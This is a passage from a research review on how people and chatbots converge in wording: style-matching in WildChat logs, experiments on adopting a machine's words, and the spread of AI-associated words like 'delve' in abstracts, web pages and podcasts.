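Even with equal scores, users could therefore be responding to ChatGPT much more strongly than people respond to each other. They could also be responding less strongly, since shared topics and uneven message lengths can raise a score without any copying. Blevins's comparison does show that users still coordinate when their partner is a machine. Showing that they coordinate to the same degree would require human conversations with messages as long and as unequal in length as those in WildChat.

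### Change over the conversation

Blevins also tested whether the scores rose or fell as conversations went on, looking at 32 trends across eight languages, two speakers and two kinds of feature. Ten were statistically significant, four rising and six falling. Chance alone would produce one or two, so some of these trends are probably real, but they have no common direction. For instance, the function-word scores of both ChatGPT and its users rose in Russian and fell in Portuguese. The steepest change was in Chinese, where ChatGPT's noun score fell by about 0.05 per turn.

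*Who Accommodates Whom?*, the study by Chen, Guan and Jeong, did find a gradual change, but only among users. It covered 1,319 WildChat conversations with a later model, GPT-4o, each at least five exchanges long. For every message, the researchers calculated the percentage of words in each of ten classes of function word. They compared these percentages with those in the partner's previous message using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the percentages are in the same proportions and 0 when the messages have no classes in common. They then subtracted the message's similarity to a random message from someone else's conversation.

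GPT-4o adapted from its first reply, which was 0.171 more similar to its own user's message than to a stranger's. Over the next ten replies the difference averaged 0.068, with no upward or downward trend. (Blevins's function-word score for ChatGPT happens to be 0.068 too, but it measures something different.) The fast start makes sense because a language model has the user's exact words in its input from the first reply. The later drop is harder to interpret because opening messages may be longer, which would make them easier to match. Half of all user messages had 18 tokens or fewer, and percentages calculated from so few words are erratic.

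For users, the difference averaged 0.037 and grew by about 0.004 per turn, or from roughly 0.02 to 0.05 over ten turns. Only "I" words and "you" words contributed to the growth. The growth was strongest in a mixed group of conversations that included role-play, brainstorming and casual chat, and absent when people asked for help with code. Chen and colleagues argue that simple priming would have affected articles and prepositions too. They think users were changing how they presented themselves, because pronouns are linked to personality and to how people relate to others.

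The change is small. Similarity rose in only 50.2% of conversations and fell or stayed level in the rest, so the average reflects a slight tendency across many users rather than something a typical user does.

Even the users' average of 0.037 probably overstates how much they adapted. If GPT-4o copies a user's style and the user keeps writing the same way, the user's next message will resemble GPT-4o's last reply. The shared topic also increases the resemblance, which may be why the users' difference was 0.055 in coding conversations and only 0.018 in the mixed group.

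The growth in similarity needs a different explanation, because GPT-4o's side was stable after the first reply. Chen and colleagues note that users said "I" less as conversations went on, which brought them closer to GPT-4o, which seldom says "I". People talking on the telephone also said "I" less over time, so this may be a general habit in conversation. But a user who says "I" less becomes more similar to all of GPT-4o's replies, including those it wrote to other users, so subtracting the similarity to those other replies should cancel out the effect.

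Any remaining effect must be specific to the conversation. It could come from accommodation or from the content. In a role-play, for example, both sides might use "I" and "you" more as the scene develops. GPT-4o's own match on "I" words also rose slightly, as we would expect if shared content were the cause, but the rise was not significant after a correction for testing many word classes. To separate the two explanations, researchers could change the chatbot's use of pronouns halfway through a conversation and see whether the user's pronouns followed.

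### How both results can hold

Blevins's flat scores are compatible with the gradual drift in pronouns, because copying at a steady rate can still make the two sides more alike. Suppose "you" words make up 2% of a user's words and 4% of the chatbot's, and the user closes a tenth of the remaining gap after each reply. The user's responsiveness never changes, yet after nine replies the gap has shrunk from 2 percentage points to less than 0.8.

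The two studies also counted pronouns differently. Chen and colleagues used percentages, while Blevins recorded only whether a message contained a personal pronoun, with "I", "you" and "they" in one class. If a user went from three uses of "I" per message to one, the percentages would change but Blevins's count would not.

The difference in models seems less important. When Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on 499 conversations with GPT-3.5, the model behind most of WildChat, they found a drift of about the same size. This drift was not statistically significant, but the sample was much smaller.

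### Shared meaning, different style

Some studies seem to point the other way, suggesting that chatbots and users write quite differently. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* (2026) analyses 148,484 conversations between people and AI from mainland China and Hong Kong. It reports that meaning converged at a rate of about 77%, linguistic style diverged at a rate of about 57%, and the AI adapted more than the people did. In *LLMs stick to the point, humans to style* (2025), Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau found a similar pattern in answers to questions. Language models' answers were closer to the question in meaning than people's answers were, but further from it in style.

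The similarity in meaning is weak evidence of accommodation, because any relevant answer shares the question's topic. The difference in style is more informative, and it can be consistent with Blevins's results. A chatbot that answers a hurried one-line question with four formal paragraphs hasn't matched the user's style, but it may still use negations more often in reply to users who use them than to users who don't. The directional score measures only that difference in frequency.

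Chang and Wang (2025), in *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry*, tested the direction of influence another way, using 1,500 conversations between people from many countries and models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They measured more than 100 categories of words, including emotional and social words as well as function words. For each category, they checked whether the chatbot's use of it in one turn helped predict the user's use of it in the next, beyond what the user's own previous turn predicted. They then ran the same test in the other direction. This method, called a Granger causality test, shows which side's changes tend to come first, though a shift in topic can produce the same pattern.

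Chang and Wang grouped users by the culture of their birth country, using national scores for traits such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. Depending on the group, chatbots followed users in 47% to 81% of the categories, and users followed chatbots in 18% to 46%. The chatbots followed more in every group, so the imbalance doesn't come from one kind of user.

The differences between cultures are less convincing. On five of the six cultural traits, the group whose chatbots adapted more also had users who adapted more. Chang and Wang interpret this as reciprocity. But they measured adaptation by counting statistically significant categories, and a group with more conversations will have more of these for both chatbots and users, even if neither adapts more.

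They also conclude that style matching increased as conversations went on, partly because it rose faster than average in 58 of 98 categories. But some categories will always be above average, so that count can't show whether matching increased overall. The conversations in their source collection were also short, averaging about 3.4 exchanges, which leaves little time for gradual drift.

### Blunt messages

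People write less carefully to chatbots than to other people. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared customers' messages to human service agents with customers' messages to chatbots. An AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness, 5.3% higher for grammar and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary. They were no clearer, no more informative and no more emotional. Zhang and Yu think users expect a chatbot to be less sensitive to manners or less able to pick up nuance.

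Someone who writes so bluntly may still be accommodating the chatbot, even though the chatbot is usually polite and grammatical. Convergence depends on how a person responds to what a particular chatbot writes, not on how bluntly they write to chatbots in general. As Chen and colleagues point out, Zhang and Yu's comparison covers only the first message, when the user has had little or nothing to respond to.

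An imaginary customer writes "please" in half of all messages to human agents, but in only a fifth of messages to a chatbot. A third of the chatbot's replies contain "please", and the customer uses it in 30% of messages after those replies and in 15% after the others. The customer's directional score is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, which is clear convergence, even though the customer is much blunter with the chatbot than with people.

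The bluntness could be a kind of accommodation. In the experiments by Thakerar, Giles and Cheshire, speakers adjusted to the speech they expected from their partner and ended up speaking less alike. Users who think of a chatbot as a search engine may likewise write in keywords because they expect keywords to suit it. Zhang and Yu can't test this with their data. They didn't assign customers at random to a person or a chatbot, so the two groups may also have had different problems or been in different moods.

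*Mind the Style* (2026) reports an experiment, which avoids that difficulty because the researchers choose the chatbot's style. People did short tasks with chatbots that had different styles, such as friendly or direct. The chatbot's style had no clear effect on the length of users' messages, their overall style or their use of the chatbot's positive words. This is evidence against any large, quick shift in how users write, but weaker evidence against the pronoun drift, which built up over several turns and was strongest in open-ended conversations rather than tasks.

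### Which users, and which chatbots?

WildChat's users are not typical. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared them with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that their mix of tasks and topics most resembled that of Copilot's most active users. They did far more programming and creative writing than Copilot's occasional users, and less shopping and travel planning. WildChat also contains large batches of near-identical prompts that appear to come from software. These surged after September 2024, and Chen and colleagues' sample could include some of them, since it covers a version of GPT-4o released that November. Their minimum of five exchanges probably excluded most of these prompts.

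Experienced users may also have less adapting left to do. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno studied how 7,955 WildChat users worded their opening requests across about 140,000 conversations. Most users settled on a few habitual phrasings within a handful of conversations, and early phrasings were 5 to 50 times more likely to recur. When users switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their wording became more varied again. Logs mostly from experienced users could therefore understate how much newcomers adapt, or how much anyone adapts to an unfamiliar model.

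Most of the logs in these studies come from models that are now retired. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It plans to end most developers' access to the model in January 2027. Current models could well differ in how much more they adapt than their users do, since post-training changes how much a model copies and how long its answers are.

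Measurements are also complicated by ChatGPT's settings, which now let users choose a tone such as "Friendly" and adjust how warm or enthusiastic the replies are. If people choose a tone close to their own, the chatbot will match them from its first reply without adapting to anything they wrote. Researchers would need logs that include each user's settings to tell this apart from the fast adaptation seen in GPT-4o.

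## Do people keep a chatbot's words after the conversation ends?

Chat logs stop when the conversation does, so they can't show whether users go on using a chatbot's words. Whether they do probably depends on why they adopted the words. Someone who says "mug" only so that a machine will understand has no reason to say it to a friend afterwards, but a word primed by the conversation might carry over. Researchers can test this in the laboratory by choosing the machine's words and checking whether people still use them once the machine is gone. So far, they have shown that people keep the words for some minutes, but it is unknown whether they keep them for days.

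### Word choice with older machines

Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, described two experiments in which people asked about entries in a small database, using a computer system secretly played by an experimenter. When a user asked what college someone attended, the system sometimes used the word "school" in its answer and sometimes first asked whether by "college" the user meant "school".

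After such a question, users adopted the system's word at the next opportunity 94% of the time when typing and 88% when speaking. When the system used its own word without asking, they still adopted it 37% of the time when typing and 58% when speaking, even though the system had interpreted their words correctly.

Brennan also varied how soon users had to mention the same thing again. When they did so at once, they used the system's word 72% of the time in the typed version and 87% in the spoken one. When they asked about several other things in between, the figure was 59% in both. Brennan reasoned that automatic priming should mainly affect immediate mentions, so frequent adoption after a delay would suggest a strategy. More recent researchers have taken continued use after a delay as a sign that a word has become entrenched, meaning easier to retrieve after repeated exposure. The same result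 can therefore support either explanation unless the experiment distinguishes between them in some other way.

People sometimes adopt a machine's words more readily than a person's. Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2010), in *Linguistic alignment between people and computers*, reviewed experiments in which participants typed names for pictures to an unseen partner. The partner was always the same scripted program, but some participants believed it was a person. In one experiment, participants twice called an object by its usual name, such as "bench", before the partner called it by an unusual one, such as "seat". Participants then switched to the unusual name 67% of the time when they thought the partner was a computer and 15% of the time when they thought it was a person.

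Branigan and colleagues concluded that people doubted the computer would understand any word but its own. A wish to be liked would not explain why people reused a computer's words more than a person's, since they have no reason to care more about the computer's approval.

Manners could still explain part of the gap, since participants may have stuck to "bench" because it seemed rude to ignore a name the other player had used twice. Another experiment avoids this problem because everyone in it knew their partner was a computer. Some saw a start-up screen for a "basic" version with a 1987 copyright date, while others saw one for an "advanced" professional edition. The program behaved identically for both groups, but people copied the "basic" version's words more. *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) reported the same two patterns across five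 experiments that included typed and spoken dialogue.

The doubts persisted despite the evidence. Participants had seen the computer pick the right picture when they typed "bench", but they dropped the word anyway. People seem to give human partners more credit for correct choices. Ivanova, Branigan and colleagues found in *Lexical alignment to non-native speakers* that native speakers of British English copied a non-native partner's words more than a native partner's, but only if they had no evidence of how well the partner was matching the pictures. When they had that evidence, they copied both partners equally.

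People copy machines for reasons besides doubt about being understood. In a later experiment, people used a conversational agent's words most when they learned that it understood only those words, but they also used them when it accepted synonyms or understood at random. Copying grammar seems to depend less on beliefs about the partner. In the typed picture games, people copied a sentence pattern from a "computer" and a "person" equally when the new sentence had a different verb, and copied the "computer" more only when the verb was the same. This suggests that people copy automatically, and that they also copy deliberately to be understood when they notice that they have a choice.

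Those computers were crude by today's standards, and a current chatbot understands both "bench" and "seat". Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, treat the old result as one case of a general habit, since speakers also reuse the expressions of children and non-native adults more than those of native adults. They note that the computer experiments relied on people's belief that the system was limited. But they also mention a 2025 study in which people copied a partner's sentence structure less when they believed the partner was artificial. The gap of 67% to 15% is therefore a poor guide to how people treat chatbots now.

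In all these picture-naming games, the partner named the same object that the participant would name later. Giusy Cirillo and colleagues tested whether people would extend a machine's way of naming things to other objects. 24 French speakers took turns naming pictures with a robot, as Pichon-Starke (2022) describes in *Do you choose your words depending on who you’re talking to*. For some kinds of object, the robot named the category, for example calling a pear "fruit". Participants then became more likely to call an apple "fruit" too.

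The effect was small and fragile. Gastaldon and Calignano (2025), in *Linguistic alignment with an artificial agent*, reanalysed the data and found that people followed the robot in naming the category in only 78 of the 1,800 trials in one condition. The result depended heavily on certain participants and a few categories, such as body parts and musical instruments. These responses were also slow, which Gastaldon and Calignano see as a sign of strategy rather than automatic priming. But many were for objects with uncommon names, and someone who can't think of "bassoon" may pause and then say "instrument" regardless of what the robot has said.

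### A game with a chatbot

The most direct test with a modern chatbot took place in April 2026. A team based mainly at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They excluded four for colour blindness, leaving 496. The team had preregistered the experiment by publishing its plan before collecting data.

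The experiment used 18 pairs of ordinary synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup", "repair" and "fix", or "glossy" and "shiny". Each participant encountered nine of them. For each pair, the researchers picked one word at random and had the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, use it and avoid the other, so some people played with a chatbot that said "mug" and others with one that said "cup".

The session began with twelve rounds of a guessing game. Participants saw six pictures and exchanged typed messages with the chatbot to work out which one it was looking at. Each picture showed an object, an action and a quality from the word list, and each of the nine words came up in four rounds. After choosing a picture and learning whether they were right, participants described the correct one aloud. They used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the other synonym 17% of the time. The rest of the time, they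 mostly used neither.

Participants then spent three minutes on number and spatial puzzles. After that, they described three new pictures aloud without the chatbot, for an imagined future player who would have to identify them. Together, the pictures called for each of the nine words once. People used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

Next, the researchers asked whether participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's language. Only 15 of the 496 mentioned its choice of words. In the last test, participants saw nine pictures, each with both synonyms, and picked the word they would rather use. They picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

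The final column of the table leaves out the descriptions that used neither word, which makes the three stages easier to compare.

| Stage | Chatbot's word | Other synonym | Chatbot's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions during the game | 61% | 17% | 78% |
| New pictures, after the puzzles | 58% | 23% | 72% |
| Choice between the two words | 63% | 37% | 63% |

### What random assignment shows

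The difference in which word participants used must come from the chatbot's choice of word. People who prefer "mug" were as likely to get a chatbot that said "cup" as one that said "mug", so over many participants their preferences cancel out. In ordinary conversations, by contrast, a user and a chatbot may both write "mug" because the user said it first, or because most people would call that object a mug. The effect also carried over from writing to speech, since participants read the chatbot's words and then spoke their own.

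The Berlin team reports that use of the chatbot's words was 36 percentage points higher after the puzzles (the rounded figures above give 35). This can overstate the effect, because it compares people whose chatbot said "mug" with people whose chatbot said "cup", and the two groups were pushed in opposite directions. No group played without such a push. If the two pushes were equally strong, each word would have appeared about 40% of the time without them, and the chatbot raised its own word to 58%. That rise of about 18 points is still large for twelve rounds of a game.

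The chatbot was also instructed never to repeat the participant's synonym, so a player who asked about a "cup" would get an answer about a "mug", much as Brennan's users asked about a college and got an answer about a school. Real chatbots tend to repeat the user's words. In WildChat, ChatGPT repeated users' nouns far more than users repeated its nouns. Someone who writes "cup" to an ordinary chatbot will probably get "cup" back, which reinforces the user's own habit. The experiment is therefore most informative about cases where the chatbot introduces a word before the user has chosen one, or keeps replacing the user's word with its own.

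### Entrenchment or something shorter-lived?

The Berlin team interprets the result as entrenchment, in which repeated exposure strengthens a word in long-term memory and the speaker later uses it in other settings without noticing. The result is consistent with entrenchment, but also with several less lasting effects.

The strongest alternative explanation is short-term priming, which may not fade within three minutes. The puzzles involved numbers and shapes, so they gave participants little reason to think of competing words like "cup". The chatbot's word did fall from 78% to 72% of uses of the two words, but the new pictures and the imagined listener could also have caused that. Two measurements a few minutes apart can't show whether the effect would level off or disappear by the evening.

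Participants had also said the chatbot's words aloud before the puzzles. Each word came up in four rounds, and people used the chatbot's version 61% of the time, or two or three times per word on average. The lasting effect may have been partly a habit of describing such pictures in a certain way. The chatbot would still have started the habit, but reading alone might have a weaker effect, and outside the laboratory people read a great deal of chatbot text without then describing the same things aloud.

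The task itself may have encouraged people to keep the chatbot's words. The later descriptions were part of the same kind of game, with similar pictures and the same goal, so a participant could reasonably treat "mug" as the game's name for that object and forget it afterwards. Few people mentioned the chatbot's vocabulary, but that is only slight evidence against this explanation, because the question was vague and someone who had adopted "mug" on purpose might not have thought it worth reporting.

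The imagined future player gives people another reason to keep the word. If "mug" has already helped one player find the right picture, it is a sensible choice for the next. It is also no harder to understand than "cup", so a change of listener gives people little reason to switch. A detailed name, however, is extra work for a new listener. In one of Brennan and Clark's experiments with human partners, pairs settled on detailed names to tell similar objects apart, then went on to sets where a plain word like "fish" was enough. Those who stayed with the same partner often kept the detailed name, while those who got a new partner were more likely to go back to the plain one. People kept the chatbot's words for someone new, which suggests that they weren't treating them as a private agreement with the chatbot.

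The forced choice is the best evidence against the explanations based on a listener. Participants chose the word they themselves preferred and still favoured the chatbot's, so helping another player can't fully explain the effect. The preference was weaker than in the spoken descriptions, at 63% compared with 72%. Some of the earlier effect may have come from thinking about the listener, or seeing both words on the screen may have made it matter less which one came to mind first. Participants were also asked about the chatbot's language just before this test, which may have made some of them more careful about their choices.

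The experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot's words outlast the conversation, but much weaker evidence that they become entrenched. The Berlin team says that a single session with a short delay captures only an early signal. Bringing the same people back a week later and asking them to describe a kitchen for some unrelated purpose would test lasting change far better. None of the laboratory experiments described here did anything like that. The team's separate analysis of podcasts covers years of speech, but it can't link speakers' words to their own chatbot use.

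### Would a human partner have the same effect?

The Berlin experiment had no human partner for comparison. The researchers describe the effect as similar in size to those found in conversations between people, but those studies used different tasks and words, which can change the size a great deal. Branigan and colleagues did compare a supposed computer with a supposed person in the same game, but they measured word choice during the game. Participants who copied the "computer" because they doubted its abilities might have gone straight back to saying "bench" once the game ended.

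The 2026 experiment therefore can't show whether chatbots pass on words any better than a talkative colleague does. Even if they don't, they could influence a language more, because one chatbot repeats the same words to millions of people, while colleagues each favour different ones.

The result also may not apply to other groups, because about 91% of the participants spoke English as their first language and 96% had already used a chatbot. People who are still learning English might take up more of a chatbot's words, since they have fewer settled habits and may treat it as a model of good usage, but the experiment had too few of them to show this.

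The most important limit is probably the choice of words. The researchers chose familiar synonyms that differ little in formality, so most participants would already have known both. Switching to "mug" means swapping one everyday word for another, with no social risk. A word like "delve" is rarer and more formal, and by 2026 many people associated it with AI. Speakers may need more exposure before they start using such a word, and may avoid it on purpose once they learn of its link to AI.

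## Which words mark chatbot writing, and how far have they spread in print?

AI-associated words are words that chatbots use far more often than people did before chatbots. The best known is "delve". Counting these words helps researchers estimate how much published text was written or edited with a chatbot. But words also become popular for other reasons, as "omicron" did during the pandemic, so researchers first have to establish which words are AI-associated.

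### Polishing human texts

The most direct way to find these words is to ask a model to improve something a person wrote without a chatbot and see which words become more common. The Berlin team that ran the guessing game, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), did this in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, a paper they have since updated. They asked three OpenAI models to polish, improve or clarify about 18,000 scientific abstracts.

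They then calculated a "GPT score" for each word. If *p* is the share of abstracts that contain the word, its odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the score is

ln(odds after revision / odds before revision)

Suppose "meticulous" appears in 10 of 1,000 original abstracts and in 100 of the revised versions. Its odds rise from 10/990 to 100/900, a factor of 11, and its score is the natural logarithm of 11, about 2.4. A word that went from 500 abstracts to 590 would also gain 90, but it would score only 0.36 because it was already common. A word that the model neither adds nor removes scores 0.

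Revision multiplied the odds of "delve" more than fifty times (a score above 4) and the odds of "underscore", "bolster", "boast" and "meticulous" more than twelve times (scores above 2.5). The exact wording of the request made little difference.

### Counting excess words

With this method, researchers have to guess which models and requests writers use. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, avoided this problem by starting from published text. They adapted the concept of excess mortality, the number of deaths beyond what earlier years would predict, to words in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they extended the 2021 to 2022 trend in a straight line to 2024 and compared the projected frequency with the actual one.

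"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as projected. For common words, the difference between actual and projected use is more informative than the ratio. "Potential", for example, appeared in an extra 5.2% of all abstracts. Some 454 words exceeded their projections by a wide margin in 2024, compared with 190 in 2021, when the pandemic was changing medical vocabulary. Nearly all the pandemic's excess words were tied to subject matter, such as "remdesivir", while nearly all those of 2024 were style words, two-thirds of them verbs.

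An excess count can't show why a word spread. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) therefore listed 50 words that had surged in biomedical abstracts since 2020 for no obvious reason, then kept only those that ChatGPT also overused when it wrote abstracts itself. They dropped "mash", which had risen tenfold, because ChatGPT didn't overuse it. Twenty-one words remained, including "delve", "intricate" and "showcasing".

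### How many abstracts went through a model?

If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, then at least 5.2% of abstracts probably went through a model. Kobak and colleagues got a higher minimum by counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. The excess was 13.6 percentage points for a set of 291 rarer words and 13.4 for a separate set of ten common ones, including "across", "crucial" and "insights". They averaged the two and concluded that authors had used a model on at least 13.5% of abstracts from 2024.

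The true figure is probably much higher, because a model can revise an abstract without adding any of these words, and some abstracts would have contained one anyway. If authors ran 30% of abstracts through a model, and this raised the share of those abstracts with a marked word from 20% to 65%, the share across all abstracts would rise by 0.30 × 45, or 13.5 percentage points, which is less than half of the 30% that were run through a model.

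The minimum was about 5% for papers from Britain and Australia, 20% for papers from China, South Korea and Taiwan, and 41% for computational papers from China. Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may be better at noticing and deleting odd words in a model's draft, so the lower figure doesn't prove that British researchers use models less. The team suspects that real use everywhere is closer to the highest figures. Later work suggests that use has grown. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) applied the same method to engineering abstracts and estimated 15.3% for 2024 and 26.9% for 2025.

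These figures are minimums only if the words would otherwise have followed their earlier trends, and there are signs that scientific style was already changing. Matsui (2025), in *Delving Into PubMed Records*, tracked 135 terms that other studies had linked to AI and found that 103 had become markedly more common by 2024. That count is unsurprising, since some terms were listed because their use had risen. The more informative finding is that the terms as a group had been rising since 2020, perhaps helped by translation and grammar software.

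Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, found something similar in 44 years of papers from CHI, the main conference on how people use computers. Long words began to spread in the 2021 papers, submitted more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Models may therefore have sped up an existing trend. But the projections already allow for a steady rise, and a gradual change in taste is unlikely to have made "delves" 28 times as common as expected in two years.

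### The wider web

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) looked beyond science in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. They ran Open Pangram, a model that detects AI writing, on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web between January 2021 and July 2026. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. That snapshot included many pages older than ChatGPT. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35%.

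The overall estimate of 10% is fairly solid. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so false alarms probably explain only a small part of it. The 35% is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and they aren't a random selection. Pew Research Center notes that a separate study using the Internet Archive also found 35% for newly published websites. AI writing was most common on commercial sites. In early 2026 the detector flagged about 9% of .com pages, 5% of .org pages and 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

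Bestvater and colleagues also counted 27 AI-associated words and phrases on pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Their frequency rose from 12 to 26 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2026. Two-thirds of that increase came in the first six months, when few such pages existed, so the starting figure may be unreliable. From late 2023 onwards, the words became only about a fifth more common, with a slight dip in 2026. Em dashes, which chatbots also use often, rose from 4 to 11 per 10,000 words over the same period.

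### Where the preferences come from

Juzek and Ward found no sign that ChatGPT overuses the 21 words because they were common in the text it learned from. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so they checked preprints, news and Wikipedia pages instead. ChatGPT used the words far more often than they appear in any of these sources.

Another popular theory is that companies hired people in countries such as Nigeria to rate answers, and that "delve" is more common in the English spoken there. Juzek and Ward searched a collection of national varieties of English and found none in which the words were especially frequent. But the test was weak for the rarest words, because most varieties had only about a million words of text, and "delve" occurred less than once per million words even in the biomedical abstracts of 2020.

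Post-training is a more likely source of these word preferences. A follow-up study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), compared how two versions of a small Llama model continued the same 9,853 abstracts. The pretrained version used "underscore" about 4 times per million words, and the post-trained version used it 125 times. For "nuanced", the figures were 0.6 and 51. Other researchers had flagged 32 words as typical of AI, and the post-trained version used 28 of them more often than the pretrained one. For this model at least, the preferences seem to arise mainly after pretraining.

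It is harder to say which part of post-training is responsible. Developers usually train a model on example answers, then on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Juzek and Ward suspect that these judgements are responsible. To test this, they made 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length and content. One abstract in each pair had many of the words the post-trained model favoured, and the other had few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workers technology companies often hire for this work, and excluded nearly half of the ratings for inattention or haste. In the remaining ratings, participants chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

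The researchers call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received well over 100 ratings. They also ran a model that accounts for this repetition. Its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only one and a half standard errors above an even split, which is too close to rule out chance.

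Their 2024 study also tested raters' preferences, with 201 participants in India, but the results were inconclusive. Participants tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI. The follow-up therefore left out "delve" and other notorious words, so it can't show directly that raters once liked them.

If raters do prefer such words, it may be because they are rushed rather than because they like the words. Someone skimming an unfamiliar text may treat "nuanced" as a sign of quality. Raters may also prefer the words because they tend to be young, and most of the words were already becoming more common before chatbots. The words could also have come from the example answers rather than from raters' preferences. Comparing copies of a model saved after each stage of post-training would show when the words appear.

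Chatbots overuse sentence patterns too, such as "not X but Y". *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes the rise of this pattern in research papers on language technology. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) suggests that models learn it from marketing copy on the web and that human feedback then strengthens it, but acknowledges that this is an inference.

### "Delve" falls and "underscore" rises

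The words a model overuses can change with the next version. When GPT-3.5 Turbo revised preprint abstracts, it multiplied the odds of "delve" by about 380. GPT-4 Turbo multiplied them by 100, GPT-4o by 40, and GPT-5 by 0.7, so "delve" was rarer in GPT-5's revisions than in the originals. Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 had also stopped overusing most of the other marked words.

*Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (Thelwall and Kousha, 2026) searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 terms. Most became more common between 2021 and 2024, but 30 of them declined in 2025. The table compares the use of two words in the MDPI articles and the CHI papers.

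| Collection and measure | Word | 2022 | 2024 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thelwall and Kousha, share of articles | delve | 0.5% | 4.9% | 2.1% (2025) |
| Thelwall and Kousha, share of articles | underscore | 0.7% | 11.7% | 21.0% (2025) |
| Kosch and colleagues, uses per 10,000 words | delve | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.06 (2026) |
| Kosch and colleagues, uses per 10,000 words | underscore | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.23 (2026) |

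Less noticeable habits have lasted longer. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (Hubarava and Ineichen, 2026) examined 638,937 preprint abstracts up to April 2026 and found that use of "delve" and "insight" peaked and then fell, while use of "across", "align" and em dashes kept rising. "Across" was also among the words that best distinguished recent CHI papers from slightly older ones.

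"Delve" probably declined partly because some writers began to remove it. According to *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025), "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in preprint abstracts after March and April 2024, just as researchers were publicly identifying them as signs of AI. That was more than a year before GPT-5, and the models of the time still strongly favoured "delve". Kosch and colleagues think the word fell only because newer models stopped producing it, since authors who were avoiding AI-associated words would have dropped all of them. But authors may have known only the most notorious ones.

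The decline of "delve" doesn't mean that fewer people write with models. A word list from 2024 will miss more and more AI writing as models change. Asking the models for a new list may not help much. When Thelwall and Kousha asked ChatGPT and Gemini which words AI overuses, the suggestions included "thus" and "moreover", but both had become less common in the articles since 2021.

### Pasted or adopted?

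None of these counts can show that writers have changed their own vocabulary. A researcher who never uses "delve" unaided might accept it when ChatGPT edits a draft, and the published abstract could be identical to one by a researcher who picked up the word from AI-written text and typed it without help. Kobak and colleagues accept that their method can't separate the two cases, though they expect adoption to be much rarer and slower than direct use. Pew's detector has the same limitation because it analyzes only the finished text.

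Words that mark chatbot writing often appear in the same paper, and this has several possible explanations. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) reports that 59.3% of biomedical papers with "delve" in 2024 also contained "underscore", and that such pairings had become much more common since 2022. A model revising a whole paper would add several of these words at once. But pairings would also increase because each word had become more common, and a person who reads a lot of AI writing could pick up several of the words together.

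The decline of "delve" is just as ambiguous, because writers may have stopped choosing it or their software may have stopped suggesting it. To find out whether people's own vocabulary has changed, researchers need language that people produced without a model's help, such as handwritten exam answers from before and after ChatGPT's release, or unscripted speech.

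## Have chatbot words entered unscripted speech?

People can't paste a chatbot's sentences into unscripted speech, so if they now use more AI-associated words there than they did before ChatGPT, they have probably taken up the words themselves. The best evidence, which comes from podcasts, suggests that speakers took up some of these words in 2023 and 2024, mainly in podcasts about science and technology, and that they have since come to use the best known, "delve", less often.

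Researchers first looked at prepared talks. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared more than 30,000 abstracts from machine-learning conferences with about 1,000 talks. Eight words that ChatGPT favours, including "crucial", "enhance" and "comprehensive", became more common in both, though the rise was smaller in the talks. Yakura and colleagues, the Berlin team behind the guessing game, found a similar rise in "delve", "comprehend", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous" in 360,445 talks on the YouTube channels of research institutions. But academics usually prepare their talks, and Geng and colleagues accept that some speakers may have used a chatbot to do so.

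### Screening podcasts for spontaneity

The Berlin team's main analysis therefore uses podcasts. Most press reports describe the 2024 version of the paper, but the July 2026 version has more episodes, a stricter test of spontaneity and data up to April 2026. In an interview with Worldcrunch about the earlier results, Hiromu Yakura said that use of "delve" had grown by 50% every year since ChatGPT's release, but in the newer data, that growth ended around the middle of 2024.

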